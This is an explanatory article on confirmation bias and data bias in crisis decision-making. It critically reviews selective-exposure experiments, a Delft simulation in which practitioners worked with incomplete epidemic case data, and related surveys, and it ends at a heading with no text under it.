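# Why awareness of a known data bias does not stop confirmation bias in time-critical decisions

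## Data bias, confirmation bias and how they are measured

People who must decide quickly often work with data that they know to be incomplete. For example, an analyst in a health ministry during an epidemic may receive case counts from twelve districts, knowing which four barely report. The minister wants a ranking by noon, so the analyst ranks all twelve on the available counts, puts district A at the top, and spends the remaining hour asking for more figures on district A. Each step is defensible, but the analyst cannot learn from those figures whether one of the four underreporting districts is worse off, and has no time left to find out before the deadline.

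Data bias is a systematic gap between a dataset and the part of the world it should describe. Random counting errors tend to cancel out over many clinics, but if four of twelve districts are missing from the data, more counts from the other eight do not fill the gap. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, weigh or interpret information in favour of what one already believes or has decided. Time pressure makes both biases harder to correct, because a deadline or the consequences of delay limit how much information a person can gather or examine. *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management* (Paulus, Fathi and colleagues, 2022) studied the two biases together in an experiment on epidemic response.

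The analyst knows about the data bias and could list the four missing districts in a footnote. To recognize their own confirmation bias, the analyst would also need to notice that the ranking has begun to influence which additional data they request. Anyone can check reporting rates in a spreadsheet, but people keep no comparable record of their own reasoning, and they tend to see themselves as less biased than others (psychologists call this the bias blind spot). A careful footnote about missing districts is therefore poor evidence that the analyst searched fairly.

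### Search, weighing and interpretation

Confirmation bias can affect how people search for, weigh and interpret information. In biased search, a person asks for a lopsided mix of information, as the analyst does with district A. Biased weighing affects how a person judges information they already have, as when the analyst treats a clinic report from A as solid and a similar one from a silent district as hearsay. Biased interpretation affects what a person takes an ambiguous item to mean. If A's counts fall, the analyst may attribute the fall to late reporting and keep A at the top.

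People who show confirmation bias at one stage of processing information do not necessarily show it at another. Vedejová and Čavojová (2021), in *Confirmation bias in information search, interpretation, and memory recall*, asked 199 people for their attitudes on four controversial topics and then tested them for the bias at each of these three stages. The bias was most common in search. In interpretation it appeared only on the more polarising topics, and participants recalled information equally well whether or not it agreed with their attitudes.

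Researchers, even those who work together, have not settled whether a single disposition underlies biases in search, weighing and recall. Berthet, Teovanović and de Gardelle (2024), in *A common factor underlying individual differences in confirmation bias*, found that people's scores on different tasks share a common factor, at least to some extent. Teovanović and Berthet (2024), in *On a generality of confirmation bias*, concluded that the three biases are relatively independent, because the correlations between them were too weak to support one general factor. The choice of tasks may explain some of the disagreement. According to the preprint of the common-factor study, *A common factor underlying confirmation bias in hypothesis testing tasks*, its 200 participants worked on variants of three classic puzzles, all about testing a hypothesis. In practice, it seems safer to assume that an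 intervention that makes people's search more balanced may not change how they weigh evidence.

### Positive tests

Asking questions that fit a hypothesis is not always confirmation bias. For example, someone who wants to know whether a stranger is an extravert might ask "Do you enjoy parties?" rather than "Do you enjoy spending time alone?" Some researchers have counted such questions as confirmation bias. The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected in 1987 that this is only a positive test strategy, in which the person asks a question to which the hypothesis predicts a "yes", but the stranger can still answer "no". Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009) accepted the objection and excluded such studies from *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, their meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier experiments).

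Whether a positive test is a mistake depends on how the hypothesis might be wrong. If A's high count might be a false alarm, caused by double counting for example, more data from A would expose it. If the epidemic might be worse somewhere else, more data from A will not help much, since almost any result from A is compatible with a larger outbreak in a district that does not report. An analyst with four districts that do not report should worry mainly about a larger outbreak in one of them.

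### The selective-exposure task

To study biased search without this ambiguity, psychologists use a task in which people know beforehand which side each piece of information takes. Choosing more supporting than opposing information under these conditions is called selective exposure. The usual procedure runs as follows:

1. Participants read about a case, such as whether a company should extend a manager's contract, and make a decision. In the versions that matter most here it is a preliminary decision, a first choice still open to revision.
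2. The experimenter offers further information, in the form of a list of titles or short summaries of articles. Half of the articles support the participant's decision and half oppose it, and the summaries make plain which is which.
3. Participants mark the articles they would like to read. Usually they may mark as many or as few as they wish.
4. The experimenter counts the marked articles on each side and subtracts the opposing from the supporting ones.

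Because the list is balanced, people who chose at random would average a difference of about zero, so a positive average is the measure of bias. Many of these experiments end once the participants have marked their list, before they read anything they chose.

Outside the laboratory, people rarely have a complete list of the available information. Reports reach a crisis desk one at a time, and staff decide on each as it arrives. Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2001), in *Confirmation Bias in Sequential Information Search After Preliminary Decisions*, therefore compared presenting information all at once with presenting it one item at a time, in a series of experiments at the University of Munich. Participants provisionally decided whether German health insurance should pay for alternative medicine. They could then request any of sixteen one-page expert statements, based on two-sentence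 summaries.

In the first experiment, 18 people saw all sixteen summaries at once and received their articles afterwards. Another 18 saw the summaries in pairs, one supporting and one opposing, and read whatever they requested from each pair before seeing the next. The second experiment, with 60 students, separately varied how the summaries appeared and when people read the articles, which the first had changed together. Seeing the summaries one by one made a significant difference, but the timing of the reading did not. The fourth experiment, also with 60 students, added a condition in which participants rated each summary for credibility, persuasiveness and the author's competence before deciding whether to request the article.

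| Experiment and presentation | Supporting articles requested | Opposing articles requested | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, all at once | 3.17 | 2.39 | 0.78 |
| 1, in sequence | 5.28 | 2.94 | 2.33 |
| 2, all at once | 3.37 | 2.33 | 1.03 |
| 2, in sequence | 5.57 | 2.80 | 2.77 |
| 4, all at once | 2.33 | 1.27 | 1.07 |
| 4, in sequence | 5.13 | 2.07 | 3.07 |
| 4, all at once, with ratings | 3.13 | 1.73 | 1.40 |
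| 4, in sequence, with ratings | 2.60 | 1.53 | 1.07 |

The figures are averages per person, and discrepancies of a hundredth are due to rounding. Without the ratings, the surplus under sequential presentation was more than twice as large in each experiment. People who saw the summaries in sequence requested about as many opposing articles as everyone else, but many more supporting ones. The share of requested articles that were supporting rose by only about seven percentage points in each experiment (from 57% to 64% in the first), so much of the larger surplus came from people requesting more articles overall.

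Jonas and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. People who see items one at a time compare each one with the decision they have already made, and repeatedly thinking about that decision strengthens their commitment to it. The ratings in the fourth experiment drew attention to the articles instead, and the extra surplus vanished. Self-reported commitment fits this account. Without the ratings, it averaged 8.40 out of 10 after sequential presentation and 6.33 after the full list, while confidence in the decision hardly differed. But each measure was a single question that participants answered after making their requests, so commitment may have resulted from the requests rather than caused them.

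The third experiment, which bears most directly on awareness, tested whether people who see items one by one lose track of how one-sided they have been. The experimenters showed 17 students eight summaries in sequence, gave them a sheet with their own requests marked on it, and then offered eight new summaries on a single list. The students could have used the second round to balance their requests, but the surplus was 0.94 in the first round and 1.12 in the second. In a further experiment, mentioned only in a footnote, participants estimated how many articles of each kind they had marked, and they did not underestimate their own one-sidedness. The third experiment was small and had no comparison group, and nobody had told the students that a one-sided selection was a fault. It is still weak evidence against the idea that people will rebalance their search once they can see the imbalance.

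The choice of topic is also a weakness. Only 16 of the 173 participants in the four experiments voted against paying for alternative medicine. In the second and fourth experiments, these dissenters (nine people in total) requested more articles opposing their view than supporting it, so both camps favoured articles friendly to alternative medicine. Some of the surplus of supporting articles may reflect this preference. The gap between the two kinds of presentation is harder to explain that way, since both groups chose from the same material.

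### The size of the effect

Hart and colleagues pooled 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants, most of them university students. The average effect was d = 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.39). The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores typically vary. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

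An odds ratio is easier to picture than d. The meta-analysis divides the logarithm of the odds ratio by 1.81 to get d, so a d of 0.36 corresponds to an odds ratio of e^(1.81 × 0.36), or about 1.92. If people must pick one of two articles, about 66 in 100 will pick the supporting one and 34 the opposing one. Dolores Albarracín, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, similarly told the Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three. Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013), in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, interpret the figure as 1.92 supporting pieces for every opposing one, but that holds only for the forced choice. Where people may mark as many articles as they like, someone who marks 40% of the opposing articles would mark about 56% of the supporting ones, which is a noticeable preference but far from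 a refusal to consider the other side.

The average also covers a very wide range. Among the 300 groups in the analysis, single results ran from −1.50, a strong preference for opposing information, to 3.32. Several conditions went with a stronger bias:

- The issue touched people's lasting values (0.51, against 0.24 where it did not).
- People felt committed to their position. In studies that varied commitment, the effect was 0.43 when it was high and 0.15 when it was low.
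- People lacked confidence in their view (0.45, against 0.23 for the confident).
- People scored high on tests of closed-mindedness (0.69, against 0.11 for low scorers), though only six groups stand behind each figure.

The bias disappeared when the available information came from poor sources. It reversed, to −0.39, when the opposing information was more useful for a task, such as preparing for a debate. This is the most encouraging result in the analysis, because it means people will choose opposing information when they have a use for it.

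Participants with a personal stake in the outcome were no more even-handed than others. Bias was also no smaller when a decision could still be changed. One statistical model showed no difference, and another showed a larger bias for reversible decisions (0.47 against 0.32). Labelling a ranking "provisional" may therefore not protect against bias. Most of these comparisons are between studies that also differed in other ways, so they are weaker evidence than a single experiment that varies one condition.

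No general meta-analysis of similar scope appears to have replaced this one, but later experiments suggest that the effect depends heavily on the setting. *Selective exposure in action* reports five studies of online product reviews, with 1,376 participants, in which the pooled preference for positive reviews was not statistically significant. Chaxel and colleagues suspected that asking for a "preliminary decision" itself creates commitment, so they had participants indicate only a leaning towards or against a purchase on an unmarked slider. They found no bias in search until participants had chosen, but found bias in how participants evaluated what they read both before and after the choice. An analyst who has sent a ranking to a minister would seem to have made a choice, not just indicated a leaning.

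### Limits of the task

Jonas and colleagues had participants vote again at the end, but they report bias as a count of the articles requested. Requesting more supporting than opposing articles does not show whether the neglected ones would have changed anyone's mind. Other work makes it plausible that the information people choose is linked to their beliefs. *Hedonism as a motive for information search* reports that people who sought out positively slanted information came to hold more positive beliefs, and held them more confidently than people whose information was more accurate.

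The task also does not establish that the surplus of supporting articles is an error. Whether insurance should cover alternative medicine has no correct answer, and a person who reads five articles for and three against has heard both sides. Jonas and colleagues call this a good compromise between avoiding mistakes and avoiding indecision, but warn that it may be undesirable when a doctor is settling on a diagnosis.

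Motives are just as hard to infer from the count. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* found that people who faced a suggested threat to their health preferred reassuring information, possibly even where it contradicted their own opinion. In that situation, a person could tick the same item on a list because they want to be right or because they want to feel safe.

The balanced list is artificial too, because outside the laboratory people have to say what they are looking for. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) showed across 21 studies that people's prior beliefs shape the search terms they enter, and that narrow search results then limit how far they revise those beliefs. An analyst who asks for "more figures on district A" will get a list that leaves out the silent districts.

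Most importantly, participants in the standard task usually have no deadline and no particular reason to distrust the material behind their first decision. The analyst has both, and knowing about the missing districts might in principle make the analyst search more carefully than the Munich students did.

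## An experiment with crisis practitioners who knew their data was incomplete

Paulus and colleagues put crisis practitioners in a similar position to the analyst's. In January 2020 they invited 24 people to a Delft University of Technology campus in The Hague to respond to a simulated epidemic under time pressure, using data with deliberate gaps. Twenty-one had done crisis work at organisations such as the Red Cross, World Vision and the US Department of State. The other three were students, included because real response teams often have to take on newcomers.

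Thirteen participants acted as external analysts, the outside specialists who turn raw data into maps and tables for aid organisations. The other eleven acted as decision-makers. Paulus and colleagues divided everyone into three groups of seven to nine people, and each group took charge of one fictional country. The experiment had three stages:

1. The analysts in each group had two and a half hours to examine the data and prepare maps, tables or charts showing which districts needed help most urgently.
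2. The decision-makers joined them for a briefing. Together they had 60 minutes to place a limited number of treatment centres, each with ten beds, on a printed map of the country.
3. The researchers asked everyone to complete a short online survey, which tested for selective exposure.

The data came from the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Because some participants had worked on that epidemic, the researchers changed the place names, raised the case numbers and compressed the outbreak into four months. They gave the analysts no reason to think that the data was complete, and told them to expect the difficulties of a real epidemic.

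### The missing cases in Niprusxem

In each country, Paulus and colleagues took the district with the most cases and split its records among the analysts. Each analyst's file held only one month of cases for that district, but complete records for every other district. The researchers adapted this design from hidden-profile experiments, in which a group finds the best answer only if its members combine information that each holds alone.

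In the country called Noruwi, the split district was Niprusxem. It had 5 cases in the first month, 20 in the second, 125 in the third and 160 in the fourth, or 310 in total. The researchers print the version of the file that contains only the first month, in which Niprusxem has 5 cases, the fewest of all 14 districts. The same table allows one to work out how Niprusxem ranked in the other files:

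| Niprusxem records in the file | Cases shown | Rank among 14 districts |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 only | 5 | 14th |
| Month 2 only | 20 | 14th |
| Month 3 only | 125 | 5th |
| Month 4 only | 160 | 5th |
| All four months | 310 | 1st |

Lemau, with 240 cases, ranks first in every file. An analyst who ranks districts by total cases would therefore send help there first. In two of the four files, Niprusxem appears to need help least. Once the analysts merge their records, Niprusxem has 70 more cases than Lemau.

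Paulus and colleagues write that participants could identify the worst-hit district only by joining their files. That is true if districts are ranked by total cases, but an analyst with the fourth month's records could have put Niprusxem first without anyone else's files, because it had 160 new cases that month and no other district had more than 147. The third month's records would also have been enough (125 cases, against at most 92 elsewhere). When an epidemic is growing this fast, recent cases are arguably a better guide than totals to where patients will need beds.

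Merging the files was also harder than it sounds. Every district except Niprusxem appeared in full in every file, so an analyst who pasted four files together would have counted the other districts four times, giving Lemau 960 cases against 310 for Niprusxem. Deleting duplicate rows, the usual remedy, would have removed real cases as well. Each row stands for one case, and the printed sample rows have no case number, so two patients from the same district, month and source can look identical. The analysts needed to keep one file and add only the Niprusxem rows from the others. Paulus and colleagues had recruited people with skills such as merging tables, so the analysts were well able to do this, but they first had to work out that the files differed in only one district.

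The researchers also deliberately left a second gap in the data. In each group, one person's file listed the number of beds at each health facility, and that column was empty in everyone else's. Bed numbers matter a great deal for this decision, because a district with 310 patients and 400 beds needs a new treatment centre less than a district with 240 patients and no beds.

### Two and a half hours of analysis

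All three groups of analysts noticed a problem with the case counts. In one group, an analyst looked up Niprusxem, found figures for the second month only and asked to see a colleague's file. Another analyst had only the third month. "We have different datasets!" she told the others. One group found the problem early and told the other two, so the groups may not have discovered it independently.

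No group noticed that one member had the bed numbers. An empty column may have seemed normal to people with field experience, since 58% of the entries for bed capacity in the original Ebola data were incomplete. A district that reports cases for only one month of a four-month epidemic is much easier to spot. The groups could not correct the gap in bed numbers because they had not found it, so only their use of the case counts shows how people handle a data bias they know about.

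Although they knew about the case counts, none of the groups produced a merged dataset. One analyst suggested uploading all the files to a shared folder so that he could combine them, but the attempts to merge them failed. In another group, one person uploaded their own incomplete file and the rest worked from it. They then no longer saw the differences between the files, which were the clearest sign that cases were missing. At the end of the stage, every group presented maps or tables based on a single member's data.

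An observer in each room took notes, which Paulus and colleagues used to estimate how much of each half-hour the groups spent on different activities. Efforts to correct the data appeared in the first half-hour, declined in the second, then rose to a peak in the fourth, when the groups realised that their data was still incomplete. These efforts declined again in the last half-hour, as the analysts interpreted the figures they had and discussed what to recommend. With about 20 minutes left, one analyst called the quality of the data questionable, said it made no sense to start analysing it so late, and turned to writing the report.

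Paulus and colleagues conclude that the analysts undervalued correction because they felt they had to deliver something presentable on time. The drop in the last half-hour and the remark about the report fit this explanation, but the peak in the fourth half-hour fits it less well. By then the groups had used at least 90 of their 150 minutes and were still returning to the problem, so they had neither forgotten nor dismissed it. They may have tried to merge the files and failed, perhaps because of the duplicated districts. A failed correction would leave the same map as a neglected one, and the half-hourly shares can't be used to tell which occurred.

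The shares are also rough. A single observer had to follow four or five analysts, who often worked on separate laptops. The first author sorted the notes into categories and discussed them with the second author, but the researchers report no measure of agreement between independent coders.

### Sixty minutes of allocation

The decision-makers questioned the data as soon as they arrived. In one group, they asked why some areas of the map were empty and whether they could trust the figures. An analyst answered that the data was not very clean, that there was possibly some underreporting, and that group members had different datasets.

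The analysts had the missing records on their laptops. The word "underreporting" in this candid answer wrongly suggests that clinics had failed to send in their cases, which nobody in the room could have fixed. According to Paulus and colleagues, people who had the missing data did not speak up when others explained the gaps, and the decision-makers did not insist that anyone fill them. One decision-maker said that "indecision kills" and that, in their experience, people have to decide on very little data.

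The groups discussed the data's limitations most at the start of the hour and less after that, with a slight rise at the end. From the second quarter-hour onwards, they talked mostly about where to put the treatment centres. They also asked for more data throughout the hour, although the researchers had told them there would be none. The participants seem to have seen the problem as a shortage of outside information, when they could have solved much of it by comparing files.

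All three groups based their allocation on the incomplete counts. Paulus and colleagues call these decisions flawed, but they do not report where each group placed its centres, or how far those placements differed from the ones it would have chosen with merged data. Niprusxem would have ranked fifth for a group that worked from the fourth month's file, and might still have received a centre. The experiment therefore does not show how much harm the use of incomplete data would have done.

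### The survey

For the third stage, the researchers told participants that new information had arrived and offered them ten datasets, each with a one-sentence summary. All ten were about "District X", meaning the district that the participant's group had just identified as the most critical. Participants could request as many datasets as they liked, with a reminder that they had limited time and resources to evaluate them. Paulus (2023), in *Bias and debiasing in data-driven crisis decision-making*, his doctoral dissertation, prints the full list. It consists of five mirrored pairs:

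| Supports giving District X priority | Opposes it |
|---|---|
| Less treatment capacity than infections | More treatment capacity than infections |
| Infection rate likely to increase | Infection rate likely to decrease |
| High damage to infrastructure | Low damage to infrastructure |
| Low share of people reached | High share of people reached |
| Many health workers infected | Few health workers infected |

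The 17 participants surveyed requested an average of 2.94 supporting datasets and 1.82 opposing ones. That makes 50 supporting requests and 31 opposing ones in total, so about 62% of all requests were for supporting datasets. Participants requested 59% of the supporting datasets on offer and 36% of the opposing ones. This preference is somewhat stronger than the average in the meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues. At that average, people who request 36% of the opposing datasets would request about 52% of the supporting ones.

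Paulus and colleagues tested the difference with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the participants' individual surpluses by size and compares those in each direction. The result was z = −2.537, p = .011, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise in only about one in 90 such surveys if people had no real preference. Dividing the size of z by the square root of the number of people gives an effect size of r = 2.537/√17, or about 0.62, which is large by the usual rule of thumb (above 0.5). However, r reflects how consistently people leaned one way, and with 17 people it is a very loose estimate. Treating r as an ordinary correlation gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.85.

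Seven of the 24 participants are missing from this result, and the researchers do not explain why. If all seven had chosen evenly, the average surplus of supporting datasets would fall from 1.12 to 0.79. The test also treats the 17 people as independent, although they came from three groups whose members had just spent an hour agreeing on a decision. If one group was unusually committed to its district, most of its members would lean the same way, and the p-value would understate the uncertainty.

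Participants varied widely in how many opposing datasets they requested. The standard deviation was 1.88, larger than the average, so some must have requested several while others requested few or none. It would be useful to know whether those who requested more were the ones who best understood the problem with the case counts.

### Testing the inference

Paulus and colleagues conclude that "awareness of bias does not automatically lead to bias mitigation". Their experiment supports this modest claim. All three groups knew that their case counts were incomplete and had both the missing records and the skills to add them, but none did. This makes it hard to assume that people who detect a data bias will usually correct it. But three groups are too few to estimate how often such failures happen. Even if half of all such groups normally merged their files, there would be a one-in-eight chance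 that none of the three did.

The experiment provides much less evidence about whether awareness helps, because all three groups were aware of the bias in the case counts. Groups that had not noticed it might have requested four supporting datasets and no opposing ones, which would mean that awareness made participants considerably more balanced. Every group also had a deadline, so the researchers' explanation that urgency kept participants from correcting for the bias rests on the order of events and a few remarks. A comparison with groups that had a whole day might not support it.

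The researchers also attributed awareness to the groups as a whole and did not measure it in each participant. The decision-makers missed the first stage and learned about the problem from the briefing, where some of them may have heard only that the data was "not very clean". A participant could easily know that colleagues had different files without realising that the top-ranked district might be the wrong one. That participant's preference for supporting datasets would be weak evidence about people who understand what a data bias means for their own decision.

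Participants may also have chosen supporting datasets for reasons other than confirmation bias. The survey offered new datasets, not the flawed case files, so a participant who distrusted the old data might reasonably have wanted fresh figures on District X. Some of the supporting datasets would also be useful to someone who had already decided to build there. A construction team would need to know about high damage to roads and clinics, for example, so people who requested that dataset may have been planning the work rather than trying to justify their decision.

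The ten datasets covered only the district that the group had put first. If a group in Noruwi had put Lemau first, a participant who requested all five opposing datasets would learn whether Lemau was better off than it seemed, but not about the 305 cases missing from Niprusxem. The survey can detect a preference for evidence in favour of the chosen district, but participants could not request data on the district where the error was.

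The researchers' larger claim, that data bias and confirmation bias reinforce each other in a "vicious cycle", is plausible but goes beyond what they observed. To show that the biases reinforce each other, they would have needed a comparison group with complete data, whose members might have preferred supporting datasets just as strongly. They also would have needed another round of decisions to show a cycle, but participants never received the datasets they requested, and the experiment ended before anyone could revise an allocation. The researchers also describe participants as overconfident but report no measure of confidence.

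Paulus and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and call for larger experiments. They suggest "mindful debiasing", which means paying more deliberate attention to the information at hand, as a remedy, but did not test it.

### Crisis experts in a later online survey

*The influence of cognitive bias on crisis decision-making* (Paulus, de Vries and colleagues, 2022), a larger survey by an overlapping team, complicates these findings. It compared three groups between March and June 2021: members of the public, government and non-profit workers, and 21 crisis experts. The team recruited the first two groups through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and found the experts through social media. The experts were unpaid and had worked in the field for almost eleven years on average.

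Participants imagined running a humanitarian organisation. In the scenario, a company developing an artificial intelligence system to predict COVID-19 infections wanted a partner for field tests. After agreeing or declining to be the partner, participants saw one-sentence summaries of ten articles, five favourable to such systems and five critical, and chose which articles they wanted to read. The table compares the results with those of the workshop in The Hague.

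| Sample | People | Supporting items | Opposing items | Share supporting | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop participants | 17 | 2.94 | 1.82 | 62% | .011 |
| Online, general public | 459 | 1.75 | 1.38 | 56% | < .001 |
| Online, government and non-profit workers | 50 | 1.78 | 1.30 | 58% | .089 |
| Online, crisis experts | 21 | 1.38 | 1.67 | 45% | .602 |

The public preferred articles that supported their first decision, while the experts chose slightly more opposing ones. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the experts deliberately challenged their first decision because they were experienced and familiar with the conflict between useful technology and privacy.

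The figures are too weak to support this interpretation. Across the 21 experts, the averages amount to 29 supporting choices and 35 opposing, and a difference of six could easily be chance. The survey was also too small to find a modest bias among experts. The public's preference corresponds to an r of about 0.21. If experts had the same preference, a sample of 21 would on average produce a z of about 0.96, well short of the 1.96 needed for statistical significance. A survey would need about 87 experts to have an even chance of detecting that preference.

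The government and non-profit workers had a larger surplus of supporting articles (0.48) than the public (0.37), but with only 50 people in the group, the surplus was not statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that a larger sample might have revealed a bias in this group, yet in their conclusion they list it among the groups not susceptible to confirmation bias. The relevant test of whether experts are less biased than the public is a direct comparison of the three groups, which found no significant difference (p = .312) and so leaves the question open.

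It is also not entirely clear what the experts' figures measure. In the questionnaire, the researchers label each article as supporting or opposing according to whether it favours the technology. But for someone who declined the partnership, the critical articles confirm the decision. The researchers do not say whether they reversed the labels for these people, or how many participants in each group declined. If they did not reverse the labels, some of the experts' apparent open-mindedness could come from sceptics reading criticism they already agreed with.

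### Why the two groups of practitioners might differ

If the scores are sound, practitioners favoured supporting information in The Hague but not online. Chance could explain the difference, but not easily. A rough calculation from the two z-values puts the gap at a little over two standard errors, without allowing for workshop participants' influence on one another. Experience alone cannot explain the gap, because nearly everyone in the workshop was experienced too.

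Commitment seems a more promising explanation. The workshop participants had argued for a decision in front of colleagues, and the analysts had spent three and a half hours on the problem by the end of the allocation. The online participants had answered one yes-or-no question about an imaginary company. The results of Hart and colleagues on commitment would predict a difference in this direction. The workshop also involved a real deadline, whereas the online participants only read that their time would probably be limited.

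The two tasks also differed in how useful the opposing information was. Online, it included warnings that such systems ignore the rights of people in need and rely on incomplete data about the most vulnerable. A responsible manager would want to read about those risks before signing an agreement, or afterwards to prepare for them. In the workshop, the opposing datasets mostly contained good news about District X, such as low damage or few infected health workers. Hart and colleagues found that people choose opposing information when they have a use for it, and the experts may have had more use for it online.

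The online survey may also have given participants an accidental hint. In a separate task on the bias blind spot, participants read a description of confirmation bias and rated how much it applied to themselves and others. The tasks appeared in random order, so about half of the participants would have read the description before choosing their articles. Experts might have been quicker to connect it to that choice, but the researchers do not report results by task order.

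A more recent study, which used a different kind of test, offers better evidence that experience can reduce confirmation bias. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 contributors to the national risk assessment of an unnamed European country and 118 master's students in risk-related programmes. Participants solved puzzles about how to test a rule or identify a cause, some of which concerned national risks. They scored 0 on an item if they avoided confirmation bias and 1 if they showed it.

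The analysts showed less bias than the students, both on questions about national risk and on general ones. But they were still substantially biased, with an average score above 0.35 in every condition, against 0.45 for the students. Knowing about cognitive biases beforehand did not explain the analysts' advantage. Almost half of the analysts knew about them, compared with a tenth of the students, but this knowledge had no significant effect on scores at the start of the study.

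Heerma van Voss and colleagues did not ask participants to make a preliminary decision and then choose further information, so their result does not show which of the two Delft samples is more typical. Professional experience might well make people better at testing hypotheses in general but protect them less from confirmation bias once they have publicly committed to a district.

### Later research

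No direct replication of the workshop appears to exist. The closest successor is an online experiment with 606 people, which Paulus reports in his dissertation. The experiment compares warnings with defaults as ways of reducing confirmation bias. It also varies how incomplete the data is, which the workshop did not do.

Fieldwork suggests that the gaps in the workshop's data are realistic. In *Reinforcing data bias in crisis information management*, Paulus, de Vries and colleagues used 25 interviews and 47 documents to study the humanitarian response to the conflict in Yemen. They found that politics, restricted access, the choice of topics and sampling all skewed the data that aid organisations shared. These organisations depend on one another's data and decisions, so one organisation's incomplete figures become the starting point for another's decisions, which reinforces the gaps over time.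 A data bias can therefore persist in a real crisis even if no analyst favours confirming evidence.

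## Why knowing that data is skewed does not correct the conclusion

In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke described what a person needs in order to undo an unwanted influence on a judgement. The person has to:

1. notice the influence,
2. want to correct for it,
3. know its direction and roughly its size,
4. be able to adjust the judgement by that amount.

Wilson and Brekke were mainly concerned with influences inside a person's own mind, such as an employer's prejudice against an applicant, but people need the same four things to correct a conclusion based on biased data. The groups in The Hague noticed that their case counts were incomplete, which is only one of the four.

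Wilson and Brekke report that in the experiments they reviewed, making people aware of a biasing influence sometimes removed its effect, sometimes led them to adjust too little or too much, and sometimes changed nothing (quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias*, 2010). One would expect such mixed results if noticing a bias is necessary but not sufficient for correcting it. However, a framework that fits all these results explains little by itself. It becomes useful when an experiment can show which of the four requirements people failed to meet.

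### How large the correction should be

Suppose that district A reports 60 cases of a disease and district B reports 40. Clinics record 80% of the cases in A but only 20% in B. Dividing each count by its coverage (the share of real cases that reach the dataset) gives 60/0.8 = 75 cases in A and 40/0.2 = 200 in B, so B has more cases than A even though it reported fewer.

Now suppose that the analyst knows A's coverage but has heard only that B under-reports. The right answer then depends on a number the analyst does not have:

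| B's coverage | Estimated cases in B | Worse-hit district (A has 75) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | A |
| 60% | 67 | A |
| About 53% | 75 | Tie |
| 40% | 100 | B |
| 20% | 200 | B |
| 10% | 400 | B |

B under-reports in every row, so knowing that it under-reports does not help the analyst choose between the rows. The ranking flips when B's coverage drops below 40/75, or about 53%. If A's coverage is uncertain too, the ranking depends only on the ratio of their coverages. B's count is two thirds of A's, so B is worse off whenever its coverage is less than two thirds of A's.

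A correction can also get the ranking right and still be much too small. An analyst who doubles B's figure to allow for missing cases may feel this is generous, since it moves B into first place, with 80 cases to A's 75. But if the analyst then divides treatment beds in proportion to cases, B gets 52% of them, when at its true coverage of 20% it should get 73%.

Even when an analyst knows the coverage, the corrected estimate is less reliable where coverage is low. Six extra reports, perhaps because one family came to the clinic together, raise the estimate by 7.5 cases in A but by 30 in B. Coverage may also fall as an epidemic gets worse, since overwhelmed clinics stop filing reports, and last month's coverage figure would then lead to too small a correction. If a district reports nothing, the analyst has no count to correct and needs other evidence, such as a survey team's visit to a few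 villages.

So an analyst who knows about B's under-reporting and still ranks A first has not necessarily made a mistake. If B's coverage is probably around 70%, A should come first. Knowing about the under-reporting should change how sure the analyst is of the ranking and what they ask for next, which should be B's coverage because it is the most valuable missing number.

### Judging from one side of a case

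Early evidence that people neglect what they know about a sample comes from a 1980 experiment in which Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett gave people a vivid story about one person who abused the welfare system. According to Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, a summary from a psychology textbook, the story made people's attitudes to welfare less positive whether or not the researchers had described this person as atypical. A case known to be atypical is very weak evidence about welfare recipients in general. But an attitude has no correct value, and someone might reasonably think less of a system in which such abuse is possible, however rare.

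Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, avoided this problem by asking for predictions they could check. In their first experiment, 137 students read about six legal disputes. Some read both sides' arguments and voted for one side as jurors. The others read only the background, or the background and one side's arguments, and estimated how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff.

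The researchers made the gap in the evidence as obvious as they could. They repeatedly told participants that the jurors had read both sides, and that each participant had been randomly assigned one side. The arguments added no facts to the background, so participants could have guessed most of what the other side would say.

Participants still leaned towards the side they had read. Those who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5, and those who read both predicted 11.3. In another experiment, 203 students watched actors deliver four-minute closing arguments on video, and the gap between the two one-sided groups was 4.9 votes, compared with 2.8 among the readers.

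People who had seen one side were also slightly more confident. Brenner and colleagues asked everyone for a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. The range averaged 10.4 votes wide with one-sided evidence and 11.1 with both sides. The difference is small, but the one-sided range should have been wider, because those people had to allow for the arguments they had not read as well as for everything that made the jury unpredictable. Brenner and colleagues attribute the extra confidence to coherence, because arguments from one side fit together better than arguments from two sides that contradict each other. An incomplete dataset can have the same effect if the missing records would have disturbed the pattern.

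The one-sided predictions were not always less accurate. In the first experiment, people who had seen only the plaintiff's side missed the true share of votes by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with 18 points both for people who had seen only the defendant's side and for those who had seen both sides. A biased sample can happen to favour the correct answer, and an analyst who got a good result from skewed data last time may wrongly conclude that such data is reliable.

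The last experiment helps show which requirement participants had failed to meet. Half of them first rated, on a five-point scale, how strong they expected the other side's arguments to be compared with those they had read. Their predictions differed by 2.7 votes depending on which side they had seen, compared with 7.1 votes among participants who did not answer this question. Brenner and colleagues recruited 149 students, but the statistical test they report fits a sample of about 85.

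On average, participants rated the unseen arguments almost as strong as the ones they had read (2.8, where 3 meant equal). So they had a reasonable idea of how strong the other side was, but most did not use it until asked. They also understood the principle. When Brenner and colleagues asked whether seeing both sides would make them more or less confident, 60% said more.

### Missing data that does not come to mind

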